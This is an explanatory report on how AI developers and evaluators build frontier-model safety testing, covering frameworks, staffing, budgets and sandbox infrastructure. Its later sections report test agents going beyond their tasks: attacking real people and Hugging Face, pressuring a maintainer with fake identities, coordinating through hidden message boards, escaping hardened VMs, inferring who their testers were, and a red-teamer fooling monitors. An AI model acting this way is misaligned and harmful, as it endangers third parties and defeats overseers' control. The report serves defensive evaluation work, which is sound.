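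Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security work could keep up. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version of the policy was still in force.

Anthropic found the 2024 lapses through its own review. Its current policy provides for an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

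### OpenAI: an early framework that needed rewriting

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, two months after announcing a team to do the work. The framework covered hacking, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

About six weeks later OpenAI published a study in which 100 biology experts and students worked on planning a biological threat, some of them with GPT-4. It found at most a mild benefit from the model, which had been on sale for ten months. OpenAI did not publish results for a new model under the framework until August 2024, when it reported on GPT-4o, which customers had been using for almost three months. The January study shows that a company can produce a single result quickly, but the eight months to the GPT-4o report are a better measure of how long it took to connect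 testing with the release of new models.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, promising a sharper focus on specific risks and clearer guidance on how to evaluate them (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also loosened some rules. The company would now address political persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models. It would also consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken suitable precautions, or even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Previously, it had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk.

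On 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated a model as High capability in biology for the first time. The model, ChatGPT agent, could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution eight weeks earlier.

OpenAI reached this point 19 months after publishing its framework, and Anthropic 20 months after publishing its policy. The two decisions came so close together that improvements in the models are a better explanation for the timing than how long a testing programme needs to mature. By mid-2025 the best models had enough knowledge of biology that neither company could still get clear reassurance from existing tests. A company that started testing at the beginning of 2025 would probably have run into the same problem within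 months.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices met new requirements in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for hacking and weapons. Manipulation is close to a category that OpenAI had dropped from its main framework 13 months earlier. OpenAI probably added it more because the European code lists it among the risks developers must assess than because of any new finding about models.

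OpenAI's main framework was out of date by that summer. After the Hugging Face break-in and the early tests of Astra, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company needed a broader framework, one that covered risks during training as well as release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so it assessed and released Astra in September under a framework it had already judged insufficient.

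There is also a dispute over who runs this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. A spokesperson denied that the team was gone (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that separate people are responsible for biological and cyber risks. That could bring more expertise to each field, but could also make it harder to keep standards consistent or to notice a danger that spans several fields.

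### Google DeepMind: tests before a policy

Google DeepMind published a substantial set of tests before it had a formal policy. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024), its researchers tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (spreading and sustaining themselves without human help) and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. The paper brought Google DeepMind to Level 1 and gave much more detail than Anthropic had in 2023.

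The policy came two months later. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the policy's fields as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For each, the company described "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. Google DeepMind already had working tests, and it aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025, eight to ten months after publishing it. This is one of the few advance estimates that any developer has given.

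Google DeepMind roughly met that date but published the evidence late. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report. Critics complained that a short report released in April did not mention the framework, and Google added results against the framework's levels within weeks. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The company may well have done most of the testing before the launch, but the public could not check that when the model came out.

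Google DeepMind has since revised the framework three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), raises the security standard for models that people could misuse and treats misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and AI research as one area of risk. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but criticises its thin governance section and the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment. Two years after its first policy, Google DeepMind had defined its levels better, but outsiders still had little power to challenge its decisions about them.

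### The companies that started with a deadline

In Seoul, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. All four published frameworks that month, although xAI's was only a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such policies. The nearly nine months these four companies took is a poor guide to how long it takes to write a policy, because they all finished close to the deadline. They then took different amounts of time to produce test results.

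Amazon released Nova Premier at the end of April 2025. In July, it published an evaluation of the model under its new framework, 14 months after the Seoul summit but only five months after the framework itself. The evaluation covered weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release. Amazon may have moved quickly partly because it could draw on methods that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had spent two years developing.

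xAI was slower. Its draft framework applied to future models, and it planned to publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date by another three months and launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report. The final framework and a report on Grok 4 both arrived in August. xAI was only about 14 months old when it signed up in Seoul, so it may be a better guide for a new developer than Google or Amazon.

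Meta reported its tests of Llama 3.1 two months after the Seoul summit, but it had almost certainly planned them earlier, so the two-month gap probably understates how long the work took. Meta studied whether the model helped volunteers with hacking or with planning chemical and biological attacks, and found no significant benefit. But anyone could download Llama 3.1, so Barnett and Thiergart's warning about published weights applies, and Meta needed stronger evidence than a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

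Microsoft's case doesn't give a useful figure for how long a company takes to set up its own testing, because OpenAI did much of the relevant testing. Microsoft published a framework in February 2025, but its most capable products then ran mainly on OpenAI's models.

Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. A company starting now may therefore have much less freedom to choose when to start than these four had. A legal deadline can force it to publish a framework on time, but test results can come well after the first framework, as xAI's did.

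### Do the results support the companies' conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined published reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually failed to explain why their results showed that a model was safe, especially in biology and hacking. He also argued that they did too little elicitation and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

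In its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would make them High capability. It therefore placed o3 below that threshold, citing four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. But o3 scored so well on one that OpenAI described the test as approaching saturation, and the model matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three.

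These results don't show that o3 was below High. To show that, OpenAI needed a threshold score separating a little help from a dangerous amount, and a reason to believe the threshold was in the right place. It published neither, and did not say what result would have changed its mind.

Answering written questions is easier than coaching a beginner through real laboratory work, so a model might beat experts on paper and still be of limited use to a novice. OpenAI could reasonably have said this in its defence. But if the tests were that far removed from the threat, they could not show that o3 was safe either, and OpenAI would have needed other evidence, such as a study of novices at work.

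OpenAI does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. Its decision on ChatGPT agent in July, about a month after Stein-Perlman's article, came closer to what he was asking for. This time it applied the stronger safeguards even though it still lacked proof of danger. That put more of the burden on showing that a model was safe, which is easier for a company to accept once it has those safeguards ready.

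Anthropic's weak point was elicitation. In February 2025 the company concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It seems to have got less out of the model than it could have on at least one of the relevant tests. Four months earlier, Anthropic had admitted to gaps in elicitation and said it was now tracking them. It had also anticipated this sort of criticism, calling the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. That may have been correct, but readers could not check it without knowing what Anthropic had tried.

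*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) made a narrower comparison and reached a milder verdict. It compared reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each company gave useful details that the others left out, which suggests that all three could improve quickly by copying one another. All three were weak at giving examples of test questions and at listing the conditions they used to elicit the model's performance.

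Companies may have good reasons to keep some biology questions secret, but those reasons rarely apply to the number of attempts or the kind of scaffold. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell a careful negative finding from a careless one. Some of these companies may have had better evidence than they published, but on the public record, OpenAI had not clearly reached Level 3 in biology 16 months after its first policy, and neither had Anthropic 20 months after its own.

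## What staff and money does an evaluation team need?

AI companies can move people from building models to testing them, but governments and independent evaluators have to hire. To test new models regularly (Level 2), a new organisation probably needs about 15 people and $7–9 million a year for one area of risk, or about 37 people and $17–22 million a year for three. Ruling out a danger (Level 3) would take more people and money. These are rough estimates, because evaluators publish job adverts, staff lists and total budgets but rarely the cost of their testing.

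### Who does the work

An evaluation team needs people who know how an attack would happen, because without them it can measure skills that no attacker needs. In its job advert *Cyber Security researcher*, AISI wanted help with its threat model and was open to hiring experts in threat intelligence, the study of who attacks whom and how.

Biology evaluations require biology experts. In its 2026 job advert *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, the AI Security Institute sought someone who could help design tests and recognise answers that sound plausible but have little scientific meaning. Without such a person, a team could raise the alarm over advice that would fail in a laboratory, or miss a dangerous hint that looks trivial to a programmer.

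Task designers turn the threat model into tasks an AI model can attempt. On the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber team, they build simulated networks and hacking challenges, equip them with real hacking tools and work on the scoring, according to the institute's *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*. A team without task designers has to rely on public test suites, whose answers may be in a model's training data.

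METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes a role that combines elicitation with running the tests. Staff in this role fit models into METR's scaffolds, run them and read the transcripts closely for bugs. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that evaluators may have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it found an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. A team that skips this work risks understating what a model can do, as happened in the first test of GPT-4 Turbo.

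Evaluation teams seem to expect staff in other roles to handle statistics. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) expects its virologist to weigh false positives and false negatives, and METR wants engineers who can tell which analyses are worth running. Studies of human volunteers need more specialised skills, and AISI's *About the Chem/Bio Team* advertises for a scientist to join a behavioural research team that designs and runs studies. Without those skills, a team might recruit too few volunteers to detect a real effect and then report that the model gave no help.

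Platform engineers keep the tests running. METR (2026) asked for at least eight years' experience from an engineer who would manage many thousands of containers (small isolated computing environments) at once. When these systems fail, they can break a model's tools and lower its score.

Security staff protect unreleased models from theft and stop the agents under test from escaping. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* covers both duties. METR tested unreleased models for years with nobody working full time on security for the whole organisation. METR's *Chief Information Security Officer*, an advertisement for a head of security, acknowledged that nobody was responsible for some areas of security. An AI company has good reason to refuse access to an evaluator that cannot protect its models.

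Leaders and the staff who run the tests seem to negotiate that access. METR's head of security advises on new access agreements before the organisation commits to them. Government teams also have to deal with other departments. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* job includes arranging shared data and access to classified computers. Without early access, a team is limited to public models, as Apollo was at first.

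### Which jobs can outsiders do?

Evaluators tend to employ the people who design and run tests, and to buy in specialised or occasional work. METR's website names 25 technical and seven operations staff, and lists advisers, research collaborators and specialist partners separately. Its head of security manages both employees and contractors. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio* would lead research by outside groups where appropriate. AISI also takes civil servants on loan from other departments.

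An evaluation team can contract out laboratory work. Active Site, a specialist group, hires biologists to run pilot experiments and to prepare cells, DNA and RNA for uplift studies. Outsiders can also build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the AI company Scale released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. But the team still needs someone on staff who can judge whether a contractor's test is good.

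### What the budgets cover

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget several times that of the US centre, CAISI, and American think tanks want CAISI to catch up. The largest of the proposals below comes from the Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The figure for AISI comes from its *About* page.

| Budget | Amount | What it covers |
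|---|---|---|
| AISI, actual | £66 million a year | An institute with more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| CAISSI, actual | About $15 million in the 2026 financial year | $10 million from Congress and about half of a two-year, $10 million loan |
| IFP, "limited" centre | $26 million a year | Basic tests, first standards and a small international role |
| IFP, "equipped" centre | $84 million a year | Everything the White House's AI Action Plan asks of the centre |
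| FAS | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Tests, emergency advice to the president, safety research and a highly secure computing facility |

AISI has more resources than its £66 million in funding. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it lists separately. A newcomer would have to pay for computing that AISI gets from other parts of the government. AISI also lists more than £15 million in research grants separately, and it is unclear whether that money comes out of the £66 million.

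ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, excluding the loan. The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 financial years, so the centre needed new money to keep its funding level. The president asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's "limited" version. Roll Call reported in June that the House bill to write the centre into law would also authorise funding.

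The FAS memo's set-up cost probably reflects the goal of holding the weights of advanced models in a facility that could withstand attacks by hostile states. The facility would need only 128 to 512 specialised chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model, but securing it would require new research. An evaluator that tests models on the developer's own servers can avoid most of this expense, but it cannot run tests that need the weights. The memo suggests borrowing secure computers from the Department of Energy at first.

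The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes $50–100 million a year, so three think tanks with different politics have proposed similar sums. All three used AISI as a point of comparison, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. None of them shows that a centre with half the money could not do the essential testing.

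IFP also makes the doubtful assumption that a suite, once built, will run for many years before it needs a major update, freeing the engineers for other work. Task design is better treated as a permanent cost. Time Horizon, METR's best-known measure, which tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, was close to saturation in 2026, and METR was already building a replacement.

METR is funded mainly by donations. To protect its independence, it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from their employees. The companies do give it a significant amount of free model access, so its budget would understate what the same work costs an organisation without that access.

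### Why hiring is slow

METR offers technical staff between $285,548 and $503,116 a year, and its head of security up to $578,583. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies, but as a non-profit it cannot offer shares.

Governments pay far less. According to the America First Policy Institute, the main US federal pay scale stops at $195,200, or at most $250,600 with bonuses, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* lists pay from £65,000 to £145,000, roughly 40–50% of which is an allowance for technical staff. Even the top of that range, about $180,000, is well below the bottom of METR's.

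Yet AISI has hired more than 100 technical people on those terms. It offers access to unreleased models and direct influence on government, which some researchers evidently value more than the extra pay. A government with a weaker mandate or no access to models could not rely on attracting staff this way.

Civil service rules also add delays. American agencies must normally follow set procedures for ranking and interviewing candidates. They can skip most of these for technical AI jobs until 2028, but the America First Policy Institute thinks attracting good candidates is the harder problem. The AI Security Institute can sponsor visas for technical staff, according to its *Careers* page, but it offered none in its campaigns for a cyber researcher and a chem-bio lead.

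Security clearance shrinks the pool further, and few virologists can meet all of AISI's conditions. Its virologist needs a doctorate or equivalent experience, a good grasp of AI and two levels of clearance. The higher level, Developed Vetting, typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. The lower level normally requires five years according to the job advert, but two or more according to the careers page.

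There is little data on how long hiring takes. METR (2026) posted a research job on 10 March that was still open on 12 June, 94 days later. An infrastructure job posted on 24 March was still open after 75 days. Both figures are weak evidence, because METR had merged all its research vacancies into the first advert and may have hired several people while it was up. METR's selection process alone can take weeks, because it may include a coding test, take-home work, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office.

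The FAS memo proposes that its new centre recruit 80 to 150 technical staff between months 12 and 18, or 13 to 25 a month. AISI's early pace is a better guide to how fast a new centre can hire. With the prime minister's backing, it hired about three technical staff a month. The memo's target is four to eight times that, and its plan to offer special pay and faster procedures does not make the target realistic.

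### Do evaluators drain talent from other safety work?

Some people in AI safety worry that evaluators hire researchers who would otherwise do more valuable work. METR counters that only two or three of its staff had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined. Critics reply that about half its staff are familiar names who have spent four to eight years around the field as students, grant-makers or part-time researchers. They argue that many of these people would be working on a related project if METR did not exist.

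Much of this dispute is about whom to count. The critics count a researcher who joined partway through a doctorate as a loss to the field, but METR does not. Some critics also think organisers and communicators are scarcer than technical researchers, so a count of technical staff leaves out the loss they care about. Both sides agree that Anthropic has hired far more experienced safety researchers than METR has.

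Neither count measures what the field lost, because that depends on what each person would have done instead. But METR's narrow count is encouraging for newcomers, because it suggests that a leading evaluator trained many of its researchers on the job, including one it hired straight from an undergraduate degree. Virologists and cloud engineers come from other professions, so hiring them takes little from AI safety research.

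### The smallest workable team

Some jobs are specific to one area of risk, while others can serve several. The estimate below assumes that each area needs seven specialists:

- two domain and threat-model experts, so that each can check the other's judgement
- three task designers, so that work on new tests continues while the team is testing a model
- two people for elicitation and running the tests.

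Platform engineers, security staff and statisticians work across all areas, so their numbers grow more slowly. Team leaders come from the technical staff, and contractors handle laboratory work. The estimate uses METR's ratio of seven operations staff to 25 technical staff, then adds one person to negotiate access. IFP assumed only one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, but a small organisation needs more administrators relative to its size.

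| Role | One area | Three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and threat-model experts | 2 | 6 |
| Task designers | 3 | 9 |
| Elicitation and running tests | 2 | 6 |
| Platform engineers | 2 | 3 |
| Security staff | 1 | 2 |
| Statisticians | 1 | 2 |
| **Technical staff** | **11** | **28** |
| Operations and access | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **15** | **37** |

AISI and METR both use more people for a single area than this estimate does. AISI's advert for a chem-bio lead describes a team of around 20, nearly three times the seven specialists assumed here, although that team also studies specialised biological models and safeguards. METR's 25 technical staff concentrate on AI systems escaping human control, but they also develop new methods and assess companies' overall risks. A team of 11 is therefore plausible only if it uses mostly methods that others have developed.

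The estimate for three areas fits the evidence better. AISI tested for four risk areas in April 2024 with about 30 technical researchers, and the America First Policy Institute puts CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30. But AISI was testing simpler models then, and METR acknowledges that its own evaluations do not yet have the scale, reliability and speed to play a formal role in regulation. A team that has to support a law will probably need more than the minimum.

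IFP's cost model gives a rough price. It allows $350,000 for each employee, including benefits and administration, and adds 10% for other overheads. It then adds 10% of that total for contractors and 8% for computing:

- One area: 15 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $6.8 million a year
- Three areas: 37 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $16.8 million a year

The model assumes a salary of $195,200. Paying technical staff about $394,000, the middle of METR's range, would raise the totals to roughly $9 million and $22 million. For comparison, CAISSI has about $15 million for its 20 to 30 people.

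The estimate for computing is the one most likely to be too low. The model leaves a one-area team less than $500,000 a year for computing, and the team may not get free access like METR's or public computers like AISI's. The totals also exclude a secure facility for model weights and any large laboratory study.

At AISI's early pace of three technical hires a month, an organisation would need about four months to recruit 11 technical staff and nine months to recruit 28. A biology team whose experts need Developed Vetting should allow longer.

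## What infrastructure is needed, and how does it fail?

An evaluation team needs computers that can run thousands of tests, keep the models under test away from other people's systems and record what happened. AISI said it had spent two years building its own when it released its Engineering Playbook, a free guide to this equipment, in June 2026. A newcomer can now copy much of that work in months. But five weeks after the Playbook came out, AI agents in one of AISI's tests began acting against real people over the internet. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and took about nine weeks to resume most of its testing.

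### The five layers of a testing platform

The Playbook divides a testing platform into five layers, which it calls Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale.

The Evaluate layer gives a model its task and scores the result. AISI's version is Inspect, which it released in May 2024. According to AISI's *Inspect* documentation, testers assemble an evaluation from parts: a dataset of tasks, an agent, the tools it may use and a scorer. They can then swap in a new model without changing the rest. If each researcher writes a separate script instead, two models' scores may differ only because the scripts do, and the team will struggle to get past Level 1. Inspect also logs each attempt, so testers can check for a broken tool or a model that cheated.

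The Isolate layer matters most for agents, because they run code. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how the software carries out a model's tool calls inside a sandbox, which limits what the model can reach. AISI recommends stronger containment for riskier work.

A sandbox can leak information to an agent even if the agent never escapes. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent worked out who was operating it, identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can find out this much about its testers may behave differently than it would if the work appeared ordinary.

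Poor isolation also undermines statistical estimates from these tests. If a model fails 12 times in a row, testers can conclude that its success rate is probably below 22%, but only if the attempts were independent. In 2026, agents at both AISI and OpenAI left messages for other agents working on the same tests. When agents can do this, they may be working as a team, and their attempts may not be independent.

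The Connect layer sits between researchers and the companies whose models they use. It records who used which model and helps control costs. Hawk, METR's platform for running large numbers of evaluations, has a similar layer. METR's *Running Evaluations* explains that testers must list every model a test will use, including any that grade or monitor the others. Under Hawk's stricter setting, the test cannot call unlisted models. Hawk also limits when one company's model may read records of tests on another company's private models. Without controls like these, a team might leak one developer's secrets to a competitor or be unable to show who had used an unreleased model.

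The Run layer covers the machines, data and computing power that researchers use every day. Small faults in it can lower a model's score and hide a dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI's standard software for calling its models drops a request that has received no response for 10 minutes and sends it again. Some models now take longer than that to respond, so Hawk keeps the connection open for up to 30 minutes by default. Login credentials can also expire during a long test. Hawk renews them automatically, but METR warns that an attempt can still fail if the tester allows fewer than two retries.

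The Scale layer lets an evaluator run the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on a supercomputer. A team can put this off if it tests only closed models on the developers' servers. Without it, studying open models means relying on another company to run them and having less freedom to modify them as an attacker might. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* says Britain gives researchers time on national machines, with grants from 10,000 hours on a single AI chip for first-time users to a million hours for national projects. Ten thousand hours would keep eight chips busy for about seven weeks.

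### What borrowing saves

AISI had already tested an unreleased model by the time its two years of building began. Counting back from June 2026, those two years started around the time it released Inspect. An organisation starting now cannot build up as gradually, because it has to test agents and so needs a good sandbox from the first day.

Apollo Research provides the best evidence of how much time a team can save by adopting existing evaluation software. It had spent about a year developing its own software and had used it for tens of thousands of test attempts. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it decided to abandon that software and build all its new evaluations on Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo estimated that moving its existing tests might take weeks, but it expected Inspect to add features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes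 for agents and tools for studying a model's internal workings. The months saved were a forecast, though a plausible one because Apollo had just spent a year on similar work.

METR made the same choice after building its own tool, Vivaria, for running evaluations and improving elicitation. On its *Vivaria* page, METR now tells new users to consider Inspect instead, and it is winding down Vivaria's development. METR then built Hawk on top of Inspect. A tester gives Hawk a short file listing tasks, agents and models, and Hawk runs every combination on cloud computers. By default, up to 1,000 attempts at a task can run at once.

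In the spring of 2026, METR released the Hawk software for others to use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions at least one government unit among the intended users. The licence on METR's *Hawk* page lets anyone download, change and reuse the software for free. That page also lists 19 versions, the latest from October 2026, so a team that adopts Hawk will need an engineer to keep up with the changes.

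Apollo and METR were both able to write their own software, but both abandoned it. A newcomer would need an unusual reason to start from scratch. A newcomer with two platform engineers and no old tests to convert might have a working system in three to six months. This rough estimate is based mainly on Apollo's experience and covers only the software.

Borrowing also has drawbacks. Apollo worried about losing control over design decisions and waiting longer for new features, although during the trial the Inspect team often added what Apollo asked for by the next morning. AISI, METR and Apollo also now depend on the same software, so a bug in Inspect could distort all their results in the same direction. This makes agreement between them slightly weaker evidence than it looks. But AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect, and a bug is more likely to be found in software that so many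 people use.

### What a newcomer has to build for itself

The same software can protect a test well or badly depending on how people configure it, so someone on the team has to understand its settings and limits. One of METR's tools checks each action an agent proposes. When it cannot assess an action, it passes the decision to the next approver on a list. A human approver can hold the action for review, but if the operator has instead listed an automatic approver that is set to say yes, the action goes ahead. METR also notes that Hawk's limits on the size of a test guard against accidental overload and are not a security boundary.

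AISI employs a security engineering team, and one of its job adverts is for a software engineer who "thinks adversarially" to build secure default settings and controls that researchers can reuse. The post doesn't require a career in security, which makes it easier to fill, but a new recruit still needs time to learn how a particular platform fails.

Premises and access are harder to copy than software. AISI counts the ability to use national security information in tests as one of state evaluators' main advantages, but handling secret information requires cleared staff and secure buildings. An evaluator also has to persuade developers that its access records are complete and that someone checks them. Hawk can help produce those records, but it can't give an evaluator a history of handling unreleased models safely.

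Even an organisation with all of this can misjudge a risk. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute published a suite for measuring whether agents can break out of sandboxes, and in early July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Few evaluators had put as much public effort into containment, but the incident later that month did not involve a sandbox escape.

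### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an older one, using seven models and a total of 122 runs. As usual in its cyber tests, it gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that AI companies use to block hacking requests.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person responsible for approving changes, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly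 avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The behaviour occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

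On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes, and staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. But the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

This was possible because AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It already had the technology for finer network controls, which it used in all its other evaluations. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected the agent's behaviour only afterwards.

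In a number of runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to conclude it could not succeed without going outside the test. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this explains only part of what happened, because some agents broke rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online, a factor that the law firm Pinsent Masons highlighted from the institute's technical report. Clearer instructions would have been easy to add, but they are a weak safeguard on their own. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, giving the agent credentials that expire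 quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Several of its teams then worked on repairs with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute reported that it had made three changes:

- It restricted internet access. Staff now have to justify giving an agent access, where previously cyber tests had it by default.
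- It introduced monitoring that watches evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside the test.
- It changed how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. This includes checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

AISI described this as the first phase. It had also begun checking old evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and planned an independent review with METR, which could bring it closer to Level 4.

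Testers can study this kind of behaviour in simulation, without exposing the public to it. In late September AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Building a convincing simulation takes longer than connecting an agent to the internet.

### How other testers lost control

In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face. This was a more serious failure of isolation, because the agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that they compromised four services in total. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents used an internal system for distributing software as a message board, where they shared credentials and divided up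 work over several weeks. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents recreated it by another method. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Some of Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by accident. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access in all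 its internal evaluations.

| Tester | How agents reached outside systems | How long the problem lasted | Main change to internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Testers had allowed internet access | Up to 3 days before discovery | Staff must justify access |
| OpenAI | Agents got around network controls | Weeks of messages between agents | None for frontier models in training |
| Anthropic | Live access in some tests, accidental connections in others | About 2 months to detect and report one case | Suspended in internal evaluations |

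The times in the table suggest that stopping a test is much quicker than discovering that it needs to be stopped. They don't fairly rank the three organisations, because they measure different things and an organisation that searches its records more thoroughly will find more old incidents.

Hiring a specialist to run the tests does not remove the risk. On 29 July, OpenAI's models were taking part in a test at Irregular, a private security company, when a configuration mistake gave them internet access. They broke into a real website, treating it as part of the exercise. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* adds that Irregular had told OpenAI of related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, so one contractor's mistake can affect several developers. Meta also disclosed that a testing error had connected one of its models to the internet,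 and the model then exploited a weakness at another company.

Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. This is slightly exaggerated for AISI, which did have general monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defended AISI's experiment as reasonable practice but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

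Monitoring software needs testing too. Early in 2026 a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned in private. METR concluded that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and that a current model would find them very hard to beat. This reassurance holds only while models do their hardest reasoning in text that a monitor can read.

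### How much isolation is enough?

Some security experts now want the most capable hacking models tested on computers with no connection to the outside world. OpenAI has moved in that direction. On 23 October, about three months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which covers evaluations as well as training, describes offline environments with several layers of protection. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software copies of a computer), reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Isolating a test evidently takes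 more than disconnecting it from the internet, and few new evaluators would have the resources to check their isolation this way.

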